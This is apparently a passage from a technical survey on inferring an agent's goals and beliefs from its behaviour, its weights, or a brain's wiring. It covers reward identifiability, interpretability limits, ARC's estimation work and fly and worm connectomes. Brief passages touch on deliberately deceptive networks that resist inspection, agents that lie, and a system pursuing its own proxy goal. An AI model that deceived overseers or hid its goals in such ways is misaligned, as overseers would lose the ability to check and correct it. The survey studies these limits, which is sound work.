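
### Rewards that remain indistinguishable

Amin and Singh attach rewards to states. If rewards can also depend on the action and on the state it leads to, more of them become indistinguishable. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which rewards an observer could still confuse after seeing unlimited data of various kinds (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022).

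One source of confusion is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state. Suppose a robot travels to its charger through a hall, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in the hall and 0 elsewhere. The robot gets an extra 9 for entering the hall and loses 10 for leaving it one step later, which discounting reduces to 9, so the two cancel. If it waits in the hall, it loses 1 for each step, and the discounted total is still zero. Someone who read the modified reward might conclude that the robot wants to enter the hall and avoid leaving it, but its best route is unchanged.

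Potential shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, so even Amin and Singh's unrestricted experimenter could not detect it. This doesn't affect predictions of what the robot will do, but it means that the individual numbers in an inferred reward need not correspond to separate likes and dislikes.

A more serious ambiguity arises when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a rat presses a lever that delivers food or a shock equally often, and that not pressing is worth 0. If food is worth 4 and a shock −2, pressing is worth 1 on average. It is also worth 1 if food is worth −2 and a shock 4. Either pair of values explains why the rat keeps pressing. But if the lever starts delivering food every time, a rat with the first pair should keep pressing and a rat with the second should stop.

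Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose an observer learns a reward from an agent's policy in one environment and uses it in another. Wherever an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, the learned reward for that action could have any average value. This is a serious limitation if an inferred value is supposed to predict choices in new situations. The proof relies on letting rewards depend on the outcome of an action as well as the action itself. A second training environment can help. If the lever delivered food 80% of the time, pressing it would be worth 2.8 under the first reward and −0.8 under the second, so the rat's behaviour there would distinguish them.

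Skalse and colleagues also studied comparisons, in which a judge sees two short sequences of events and picks the better one. A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. An infallible judge reveals only the order of the sequences. But suppose the judge's mistakes follow a known formula, under which the judge picks the better sequence 73% of the time when it is better by 1 point and 95% of the time when it is better by 3. The error rate then shows how much better one sequence is than the other. With unlimited comparisons of sequences of any length, the observer could recover the reward for every step that can actually occur. The observer must know the formula exactly, though, and Skalse and colleagues warn that people rarely behave as such formulas assume.

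### When the agent may be irrational

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) dropped the assumption that the agent is good at getting what it wants. It describes an agent as a reward together with a planner, which is the rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

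Suppose Max is offered cake or fruit every evening and always takes the cake. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | cake 1, fruit 0 | cake |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | cake −1, fruit 0 | cake |
| Indifferent: takes cake whatever the rewards are | any, such as 0 for both | cake |

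The same construction works for a policy of any complexity. If the reward is 1 for what the agent would do in each situation and 0 for everything else, a planner that takes the most rewarding action at each moment reproduces the policy. So does a planner that takes the least rewarding action, if the signs of the rewards are reversed. A planner that ignores rewards can contain the whole policy, so any reward is compatible with any behaviour.

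Amin and Singh's remedy does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so there are no further experiments to run.

Scientists often prefer the simplest of rival explanations, and McCarthy's criterion of economy for ascribing goals is similar. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for Max's complete policy has a million characters. No planner and reward that fit him can have a much shorter program, because adding one instruction to that program, to apply the planner to the reward, would produce his policy. But the indifferent planner with a zero reward needs only the policy and a few extra characters, so it is among the simplest explanations, as are the two built from a reward of 1 or −1 for whatever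 he does.

Even if someone found the explanation that best matches our judgement of Max, with a reward for his real preferences and a planner for his real mistakes, simplicity wouldn't separate it from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back would make the explanation only a few characters longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Max wants something or its opposite.

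Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would endorse is more complicated than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct explanation would have to include such details, even though people from different cultures, and sometimes the same person on different occasions, disagree about what counts as rational. The claim that this explanation is more complicated is a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation. The rest of their argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer has a very short name. In ordinary languages the operations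 involved are short, and they argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not fix the simplicity criterion.

The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of Max's behaviour, because all the explanations give the same policy. But it matters to a friend who wants to help him, because the friend would buy him cake under the first explanation and hide it under the second. Teaching Max to plan better and then watching him would not settle the question by itself. If he switched to fruit, the lessons might have corrected a mistake or changed what he wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss the same difficulty with manipulative advertising, where a purchase may reflect the buyer's preferences or show that the advertisement overrode them.

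To choose between the explanations, an observer needs assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they make random mistakes but choose better options more often. This excludes the anti-rational and indifferent planners. But under this assumption, every systematic mistake looks like a preference, so someone who always starts work too late appears to prefer missing deadlines. Owain Evans and colleagues instead specified particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and inferred the strength of those biases along with the person's preferences. This works better if the list of biases is right.

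Evolution gives a reasonable ground for dismissing the anti-rational Max, since it would quickly remove creatures that worked against their own goals. But this argument uses knowledge about where people came from, not just a record of what they do, and it supports only approximate rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann consider explaining human biases as good strategies for ancestral environments, and reply that this would equate people's goals with evolution's, which are different.

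People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. Lewis's principles of interpretation are assumptions of this kind.

As with Sam and the wasabi, beliefs can hide a preference even when the agent is rational. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which he can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls, so the player with the better hand will win the money. She may want to win and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the tens. In this hand the two goals are opposites, but either would explain her call. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards could show which one she has, and inspecting her decision procedure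 might too.

### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Beliefs can make an agent unpredictable even if an observer knows exactly what it wants. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show this with an imaginary medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its utility is 1 if the patient's outcome is good and 0 if bad. It knows exactly how often each treatment works in its current environment, and it picks the one with the higher expected utility.

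A hidden factor, U, divides the patients into five equally common types. U affects both the outcome and a blood pressure variable, Z, which is either 0 or 1. The hospital considers using the system for patients who take a second drug, which fixes Z at 1. The table shows the outcomes in the original environment, followed by the outcomes that two possible world models predict for the new patients. A world model is the agent's account of how its surroundings work, including what its own actions would cause.

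| Patient type (U) | Usual Z | Usual outcome, treatment 0 / 1 | Model 1 with Z fixed at 1, treatment 0 / 1 | Model 2 with Z fixed at 1, treatment 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

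Both models predict the usual outcomes perfectly, so a system with either model would choose treatment 1 in the original environment. With Z fixed at 1, the first model gives expected utilities of 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1. The second gives 0.8 and 0.4, so a system that used it would switch to treatment 0. Even though the system's goal is known, no amount of data from the original environment could show which treatment it would choose with Z fixed at 1.

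The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure variable was never 1 in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues' main theorem follows from this. An observer can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative would still be better if it failed for everyone whose response to the new condition nobody has seen, and the decision succeeded for all of them. In the example, treatment 1 is certain to help types 1 and 4, so its success rate is at least 0.4. Treatment 0 is certain to help only type 4 but might also help the three unseen types, so its success rate could be as high as 0.8, and the observer cannot rule it out. The observer cannot rule out treatment 1 either, because treatment 0's success rate could be as low as 0.2 and treatment 1's could be as high as 1.

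If Z had been 1 for nine patients in ten, only a tenth of the cases would have been unseen, and a clear advantage for one treatment would have been enough to predict the choice. Data from more environments also narrow the range of possible models. But Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer cannot rule out any decision if the system knows only that the blood pressure mechanism has changed, and not how.

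These results assume that the observer knows the system's utility, so the uncertainty comes entirely from its beliefs. An observer who is also unsure of the system's goal can infer less. Bellot and colleagues consider a system that has learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the outcome that the doctors measure. If the two agree at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the observer can still put some limits on how strongly the system might prefer one treatment, but the limits are wider. If the observer knows of no relation between the two, the system's past behaviour puts no limits on its preferences in the new environment.

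The impossibility holds for an observer who has only this evidence. Someone who knew more about the causes of the disease, and could be sure that the system knew it too, could rule out some of the models.

### Recovering an agent's beliefs when its goal is known

If an observer knows an agent's goal and can vary its environment, the agent's choices can reveal a great deal about its beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives another example with two treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment works, and an experimenter sets the probability that it favours the second. Suppose the agent switches from the first treatment to the second when this probability reaches 75%. At that point it must regard them as equally good, so 25% of the first treatment's cure rate equals 75% of the second's. The agent therefore acts as if the first treatment, when it works, is three times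 as effective as the second.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt turned this method into a theorem in 2024. They consider an agent that knows which change the experimenter has made and responds nearly optimally to each of a wide range of changes. For almost all environments of the kind they study, the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility. If the agent is perfectly optimal, the model is exact. Levine points out that a thermostat would fail such a test, because if someone connected its output to an air conditioner, it would cool the room whenever it was too cold.

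Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that carry out instructions with several steps. Suppose a robot is pushing a door that opens on 70% of attempts. An experimenter tells it to get either at most k openings or more than k in 100 attempts, and to show which it has chosen by its first action. A competent robot will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It will switch when k is close to 70, so the experimenter can estimate the probability from its choices.

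Their theorem covers agents whose chance of success on every goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the true probability of some result is P, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an outcome has a probability of 0.5 and the agent handles goals of 51 steps perfectly, the error is at most 0.1. The same limit holds for an agent with half the best possible chance of success on goals of 101 steps. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error in the extracted model was still low and shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

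The method does not work for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally without its policy revealing anything about the environment's probabilities. Their proof for longer goals assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can observe only part of that state.

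The theorem shows that the environment's true probabilities can be recovered from a competent agent's policy, which must reflect them. It does not show how the agent represents those probabilities or whether it uses them to plan. To recover the agent's own beliefs, which may be false, Richens and colleagues replace the assumption that the agent succeeds in the real world with the assumption that it acts nearly optimally according to its own model. The same procedure then returns that model.

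Richens and colleagues describe planning, inverse reinforcement learning and their own method as three versions of one problem. Planning finds the best policy from the environment and the goal, inverse reinforcement learning narrows down the possible goals from the environment and the policy, and their method recovers the environment from the goal and the policy. Levine notes that without further assumptions, an agent's goal and world model cannot both be recovered from behaviour alone, because many pairs of goal and world model fit the same behaviour.

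Combining the methods might get round this for an artificial agent that accepts instructions. An experimenter could extract the agent's world model from its behaviour on tasks with assigned goals, then use that model to infer what it pursues when it has no assigned goal. This would require the agent to use the same model in both settings and to be trying to achieve the goals it was given, which is itself a claim about what the agent values.

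## What can be proved about inferring goals from a complete description

An observer who has only watched an agent can rarely be sure what it would do in a situation it has never faced, but one who has all its weights or code can sometimes work it out.

### What the weights add

The rule that changes a unit's negative results to 0 is called ReLU (rectified linear unit). Suppose a network with two ReLU units scores portions of food by their size, x:

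y = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 9)

A program then takes the portion with the highest score. In every test, the portions are between 0 and 8, so the second term is always 0, y equals x, and the program takes the larger portion. Someone who watched a thousand such tests would probably conclude that it always prefers more food.

The weights show that the program does not always prefer the larger portion. The second unit switches on when x passes 9, and from there each extra unit of food adds 1 to the score and subtracts 2, so the score falls and equals 18 − x. Offered portions of 8 and 14, the program will score them 8 and 4 and take the smaller one. A test with a large portion would also have revealed this, but only if the tester had thought to try one. From the weights we can also prove, as we could not from any finite number of tests, that the score never exceeds 9, because it changes direction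 only at 0 and 9 and follows a straight line everywhere else.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict what networks will do from their weights, applied this kind of analysis to small trained networks. The smallest one described in its *AlgZoo* has 10 weights and has to indicate the smaller of two numbers. ARC divided all possible pairs of numbers into six regions, each with a simple formula for the network's output. In four regions, the weights guarantee a correct answer. In the other two, the network gives the two numbers slightly unequal importance, so it makes mistakes when they are nearly equal. From the size of this imbalance, ARC predicted about one error in 13,000 pairs, very close to the measured rate. Finding the error rate by testing would have taken tens of thousands of trials.

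The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the calculation, so the method soon becomes impractical. ARC's researchers more or less understand a network with 32 weights. In one with 432 weights, they worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units approximately compute, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy well.

### Questions that no method can always answer

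Computer scientists have proved that some questions about programs cannot be answered by any general method, even with access to all the code. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever sell a certain house. For any program P that has nothing to do with houses, we could write a new program that runs P and then sells the house. The new program would sell the house if and only if P stops, so such a checker could also determine whether P stops, which Turing showed is impossible in general.

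Henry Rice generalised the argument in 1953. He proved that if some programs have a certain property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. If having a goal means behaving in a certain way, Rice's theorem applies to goals too.

But the theorem allows proofs about particular programs, such as the one that chooses food. It also depends on programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory. A network that passes its input once through a fixed series of layers always stops. If its inputs have a limited range and number of digits, there are finitely many of them, and a computer could in principle try them all.

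In practice there may be far too many inputs to try. There are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, or about 10^236. Checking a ReLU network region by region avoids trying every input, but each unit can be on or off, so 300 units have up to 2^300 combinations, about 10^90.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network, which means determining whether any permitted input makes it break a given rule, is NP-complete. Running the network once is enough to check whether a particular input breaks the rule. But a method that could always find such an input quickly could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known.

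Finding out how a network produces its behaviour can be hard too. Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces a given behaviour by itself. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of this search are intractable, often even when an approximate answer would be enough. Some less ambitious searches are feasible.

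These results describe the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to analyse, though perhaps not if it is deliberately deceptive. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* notes that most cryptographers think it is possible to disguise a program so thoroughly that no feasible inspection of its code reveals more than its behaviour does.

### Several explanations for one network

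A search for an explanation can also find too many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is, and accept either case.

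To find out how the network did it, they first deleted parts of it in every possible combination and kept the 85 circuits that still gave the right answers. They then tried to match the units in each circuit to logical operations such as "and" and "or", and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in total.

In their second approach, the researchers started from two candidate algorithms and looked for units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested each match by replacing the units' values with those from a different input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

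Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from 2 units to 5, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

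The weights determine every step of the network's calculation, so the ambiguity arises only when someone tries to summarise that calculation as a simpler algorithm. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Some of the ambiguity may come from lenient tests, since a circuit that can perform the task after the rest of the network is removed may not be the part that performs it in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to include a reason for anything it leaves out.

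A more relaxed view is that any explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for many purposes, but explanations that have made the same predictions in every test so far may make different ones after an engineer changes some of the weights.

### From a computation to a goal

Knowing an agent's mechanism can settle some questions that its choices leave open. The food program's score for a portion of any size x can also be written as 9 − |x − 9|. The original formula suggests two tendencies, one towards food and one against excess, while this one suggests a single target of 9. The program's choices cannot distinguish these descriptions, because the two formulas always give the same score. Its weights support the first description, since each tendency has its own unit. If an engineer deletes the unit that counts against excess, the program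 will start taking the largest portion available.

It is harder to tell from the code whether the score represents something the program wants. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the score could be a reward that the program maximises, or it could measure what the program dislikes, with a planner that picks the option it dislikes most. Even a variable named "reward" would only show what the programmer intended. The code is evidence against a planner that ignores rewards, since changing the scores changes the choice.

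To infer a system's goal from its computation, an observer needs a bridging rule, which specifies what a system must be like to count as having a particular goal. Such a rule is a decoder that maps complete descriptions of systems to goals.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, proposed one for cellular automata, which are simple artificial universes made of cells that change step by step under fixed laws. Nothing in such a universe is marked as an agent, so the rule must apply to any pattern of cells. It uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that a structure s has the utility function u:

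P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(u) is the plausibility of the goal u before seeing the structure s, and it is higher for goals with short descriptions. P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose s. Dividing by P(s) makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

Suppose the structure is a thermostat and there are only three candidate goals, with made-up probabilities.

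| Candidate goal | P(u) | P(s given u) | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 degrees at all times | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 94% |
| No preference | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 4% |
| 20 degrees on weekdays, 5 at weekends | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 2% |

The thermostat probably has the first goal, because that goal is simple and someone who had it would be relatively likely to choose a thermostat. Under this rule, an effect that almost anything would have is not a reason to attribute a goal to a structure. Nearly every object increases disorder, for example, so someone who wanted disorder would have little reason to choose a thermostat.

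Oesterheld assumes that having a goal amounts to being what someone with that goal would choose. Oddly, this assigns some probability to a brick having the goal of holding a door open, because a brick would be a fairly good choice for someone who wanted to do that. The method also assigns goals mainly on the basis of a structure's effects, so Block's machine with its stored conversations would get much the same goals as a person who talked in the same way. Oesterheld acknowledges that the probabilities are partly subjective, that no computer could carry out the full calculation, and that there is no "true intention" behind the structure to be discovered.

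Vanessa Kosoy's proposal begins by asking which programs are running. The theory that Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, present takes a hypothesis about the physical world and about the results of computations. A procedure called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe is carrying out. Once it has picked out a program, Kosoy's rule compares the program with others generated at random, with shorter ones more likely. Each possible utility function U gets a weight proportional to

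2^(−K(U)) / p(U)

Here K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the utility function U, and p(U) is the probability that a random program would score at least as high on U as the actual program does. A utility function gets a high weight if it is simple and few random programs would score that high on it. For example, if U takes 12 bits to describe and about one random program in a million (2^−20) scores at least as high, its weight is 2^−12 / 2^−20 = 2^8, or 256.

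The rule gives low weight to all three degenerate explanations. If the reward is always zero, every program does equally well, so p(U) is 1 and the weight is less than 1. If the agent is assumed to work against its own goal, almost any random program would do better, so the weight is again small. The third explanation rewards the agent for whatever it does, so the agent serves this reward perfectly. But if the agent's policy takes a million bits to describe, the reward takes about a million bits too, and the chance that a random program would follow the same policy is roughly 2^−1,000,000. The two effects cancel, leaving a weight near 1.

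Kosoy's rule therefore avoids the problem with relying on simplicity alone, but only by assuming that an agent serves its goals better than a random program would. The rule would assign the wrong goals to an agent that was consistently worse than chance at getting what it wanted. Finding the shortest description of a utility function is also impossible in general. Kosoy argues that the rule is not purely behavioural, because it depends on the calculations a program makes on its computer as well as the program's effects on the outside world.

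In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy says the strongest objection is that human preferences appear to conflict with the theory's monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never prefer that fewer computations take place. But many people would want a computer simulation of a person in pain to stop.

A complete description already predicts every choice, so successful predictions can't show which bridging rule is right. Both rules exclude the anti-rational explanation by assuming the agent has some competence. That assumption is sensible for most agents, but no one has found it in the code.

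### Goals outside the weights

A network's weights may be only part of the agent. Suppose the food-scoring network reads its threshold, t, from a separate file:

y = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − t)

The weights are still enough to prove that the score turns downward at t, but only the file gives its value, 9. Changing that value to 30 could alter the program's choices without changing any weights. Those choices also depend on the surrounding software. If it picked the lowest score instead of the highest, the program would take the smallest portion in every test between 0 and 8.

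Language models work in a similar way when companies use them as agents. A prompt supplies the model's instructions, stored memory holds its notes from earlier sessions, and other software controls which tools it can use. If a user asks for the cheapest flight, the goal normally lasts only until the model has booked it. But if the software loads the same instruction at the start of every session, the whole system has a lasting tendency to favour cheap flights, which is enough to count as a value, even though the model's weights may contain only a general tendency to follow instructions.

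Stored memory also makes an agent's later goals depend on future events. If an agent can write notes that change what it pursues, an inspector who wants to know its goals next month would need to predict what it will read and write before then. If its memory could grow without limit, Rice's theorem would apply again.

### Estimating behaviour from weights

Proving that a network will never do something is often too difficult, but it may be enough to estimate how often it would. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting how often the behaviour occurs. Rare events require too many runs for this to work well. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a disaster that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The disaster has a probability of 10^−18, so sampling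 would take about 10^18 runs. An analyst who knew about the three conditions could measure each one separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

ARC's researchers conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, an algorithm can always estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with the same amount of computing. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The explanation may be as long as the list of weights and need not make sense to a human.

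*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) gives a way to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it, when those weights are random. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.) Suppose a ReLU unit has two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its weights are 3 and 4. The weighted sum of the inputs follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The unit outputs this sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.

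Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow exact bell curves. The method tracks these departures with statistics called cumulants, which it calculates one layer at a time. Wu and colleagues prove that, for small enough errors and a fixed number of layers, it reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of units in each layer. Their proof covers units with polynomial rules, but they also tested the method on ReLU networks. With 256 units per layer and four hidden layers, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

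It did especially well on rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as it takes to sample 5,695 runs, it had a typical error of under 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. Sampling that many runs would usually have found no such events.

But these networks had not learned anything, so they had no goals to find. Training can make particular combinations of units very important, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* predicts that the algorithm would need extra information about where they are. ARC plans to collect this information by watching the training process. Its researchers have made partial progress on networks with one trained layer, but they would still consider it a major breakthrough to do as well as sampling on the trained network with 432 weights.

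The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd therefore organised a contest in 2026 to find better methods. Its second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units each, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). One entrant's report, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), describes combining a calculation from the network's weights, counted at 75%, with an estimate from sampled runs, counted at 25%. The combination was more accurate than either method alone because their errors differed.

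Even a perfect estimator would need someone to specify what to count. For example, it might show how often an agent would lie without showing what the agent hoped to gain. It would also need information about the agent's surroundings. The Alignment Research Center points out that no analysis of a chatbot can show how often people will ask it for help with homework rather than relationships.

Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* that people can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks good explanations of such models very likely exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the models. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

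## How well wiring diagrams predict brain activity and behaviour

A connectome leaves out much that a network's weights would include, so a wrong prediction from it may result from gaps in the data. Researchers have measured how well wiring alone predicts brain activity and behaviour, mostly in roundworms and fruit flies.

### What goes into a connectome

Software turns images of a sliced brain into a connectome by tracing each neuron and marking where it seems to form synapses, and people correct the mistakes. Labcompare's *First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and Body* describes a map of the brain and the nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) that took thousands of sections and millions of images.

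*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated fly built from a map with 172,433 cells, 11.75 million connected pairs and 35.7 million synapses. A separate program had predicted from the images which chemical transmitter each neuron releases, which is a clue to whether the neuron excites or inhibits others.

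Even the synapse counts are estimates. Kenyon cells are neurons that carry information about smells to the parts of a fly's brain where it learns about them. They average about 37 outgoing synapses in this map but about 200 in an earlier one, probably because the software used for this map missed many synapses.

### What the map leaves out

The predicted transmitter can be wrong. In a living fly, a large neuron called APL keeps most Kenyon cells quiet by releasing an inhibitory transmitter. The program predicted an excitatory one, so in the simulation APL excited the Kenyon cells instead.

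The number of synapses doesn't show how much a connection matters, either. When something touches a worm's tail, sensory neurons called PLM make the worm speed up. They form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but biologists who killed individual cells with a laser found that only one of those classes is essential for the response. PLM connects to that class through just two chemical synapses and two electrical ones.

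Electrical synapses, which let current pass directly from one neuron to another, are hard to see in electron microscope images. When a fly escapes from an approaching object, a neuron called the giant fibre activates a take-off motor neuron partly through an electrical synapse. The map that Minnick and colleagues used has only 13 chemical synapses between the giant fibre and this motor neuron, counting both sides of the body, or 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. In the simulation, the signal got through only after they added a connection worth about 100 synapses on each side to represent the electrical synapse.

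Neurons also differ in their ion channels, the pores that control how a cell responds to its input. Experimenters linked two crab neurons that are not normally connected, using a computer to imitate inhibitory synapses between them. The cells fired in turn. Changing the strength of one membrane current greatly changed the length of the cycle, although the wiring stayed the same.

Neuromodulation is chemical signalling that changes how neurons and synapses work without changing the wiring. In the worm, for example, a receptor called NPR-1 can effectively silence a group of electrical synapses that makes worms gather. The chemicals involved often spread well beyond the synapse, so an electron microscope cannot show where they act.

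A map of a dead brain also doesn't record which neurons were firing. The steering neuron DNa02 turns a walking fly by shortening the steps on one side. When Minnick and colleagues activated it in an otherwise silent simulation, the fly turned the wrong way because the leg neurons had no activity for DNa02 to reduce. When they added background input from the smell receptors, activating the right DNa02 neuron turned the fly in the correct direction.

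Finally, behaviour depends on the body and its surroundings. Minnick and colleagues recorded the commands that guided simulated flies to odour sources, then replayed the same commands from a starting position rotated by 30 degrees. The flies reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when they started from the same rotated position but could use their senses.

A richer map could include most of what a connectome omits, such as ion channels, receptors and electrical synapses, because these are physical parts of a brain. Static structure therefore contains more information than a connectome does. But researchers would have to observe the living animal to learn its current neural firing and mixture of chemicals.

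### One circuit with several outputs

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 27 neurons that controls the movements of a crab's stomach. Neurophysiologists worked out its wiring by recording from its cells. The ganglion produces a pyloric rhythm, which runs continuously and has three phases, and a gastric mill rhythm, which starts only when sensory signals trigger the release of neuromodulators. Many of the neurons can switch from one rhythm to the other. Neuromodulators can alter every neuron and synapse in the circuit, so a connection that has no effect in one mixture of neuromodulators may be strong in another.

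Different circuit settings can also produce the same activity. In a simulated circuit of five neurons, two fired in a fast rhythm, two fired in a slow one, and the fifth could join either pair. Weakening any one of three sets of connections made the fifth neuron switch rhythms. *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder, 2004) simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified pyloric circuit, with different cell properties and synapse strengths. Hundreds of thousands produced a realistic rhythm.

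The same problem arises with approach and avoidance, which are closer to values than a stomach rhythm is. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons, has a sensory neuron called ADL that detects a chemical released by other worms. ADL's chemical synapses make the worm avoid the chemical, while its electrical synapses promote gathering with other worms. Someone who inspected the wiring would find pathways for both responses starting at ADL, but which response prevails depends on the worm's sex and chemical state. The worm may still have a lasting value, such as avoiding the chemical in certain conditions, but the connectome doesn't specify those conditions.

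### Synapses and signals in the worm

Many scientists hailed the first map of the worm's synapses, published in 1986, as a blueprint for the flow of signals in its brain, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025). Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023) by activating neurons one at a time. They bred worms whose neurons they could activate with light and observe under a microscope. They held each worm still, activated a neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. With 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, showed a reliable response.

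Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other than neurons several steps apart, but many directly connected pairs showed no response. Randi and colleagues also simulated the whole network, to allow for signals that travel by indirect routes. They took connection strengths from the connectome, estimated the signs from gene activity and made standard assumptions about the cells. The simulation predicted the size of the responses less accurately than guessing the average response for every pair. Fitting the signs and strengths to the recordings, without adding any connections, improved the predictions, but they were still poor.

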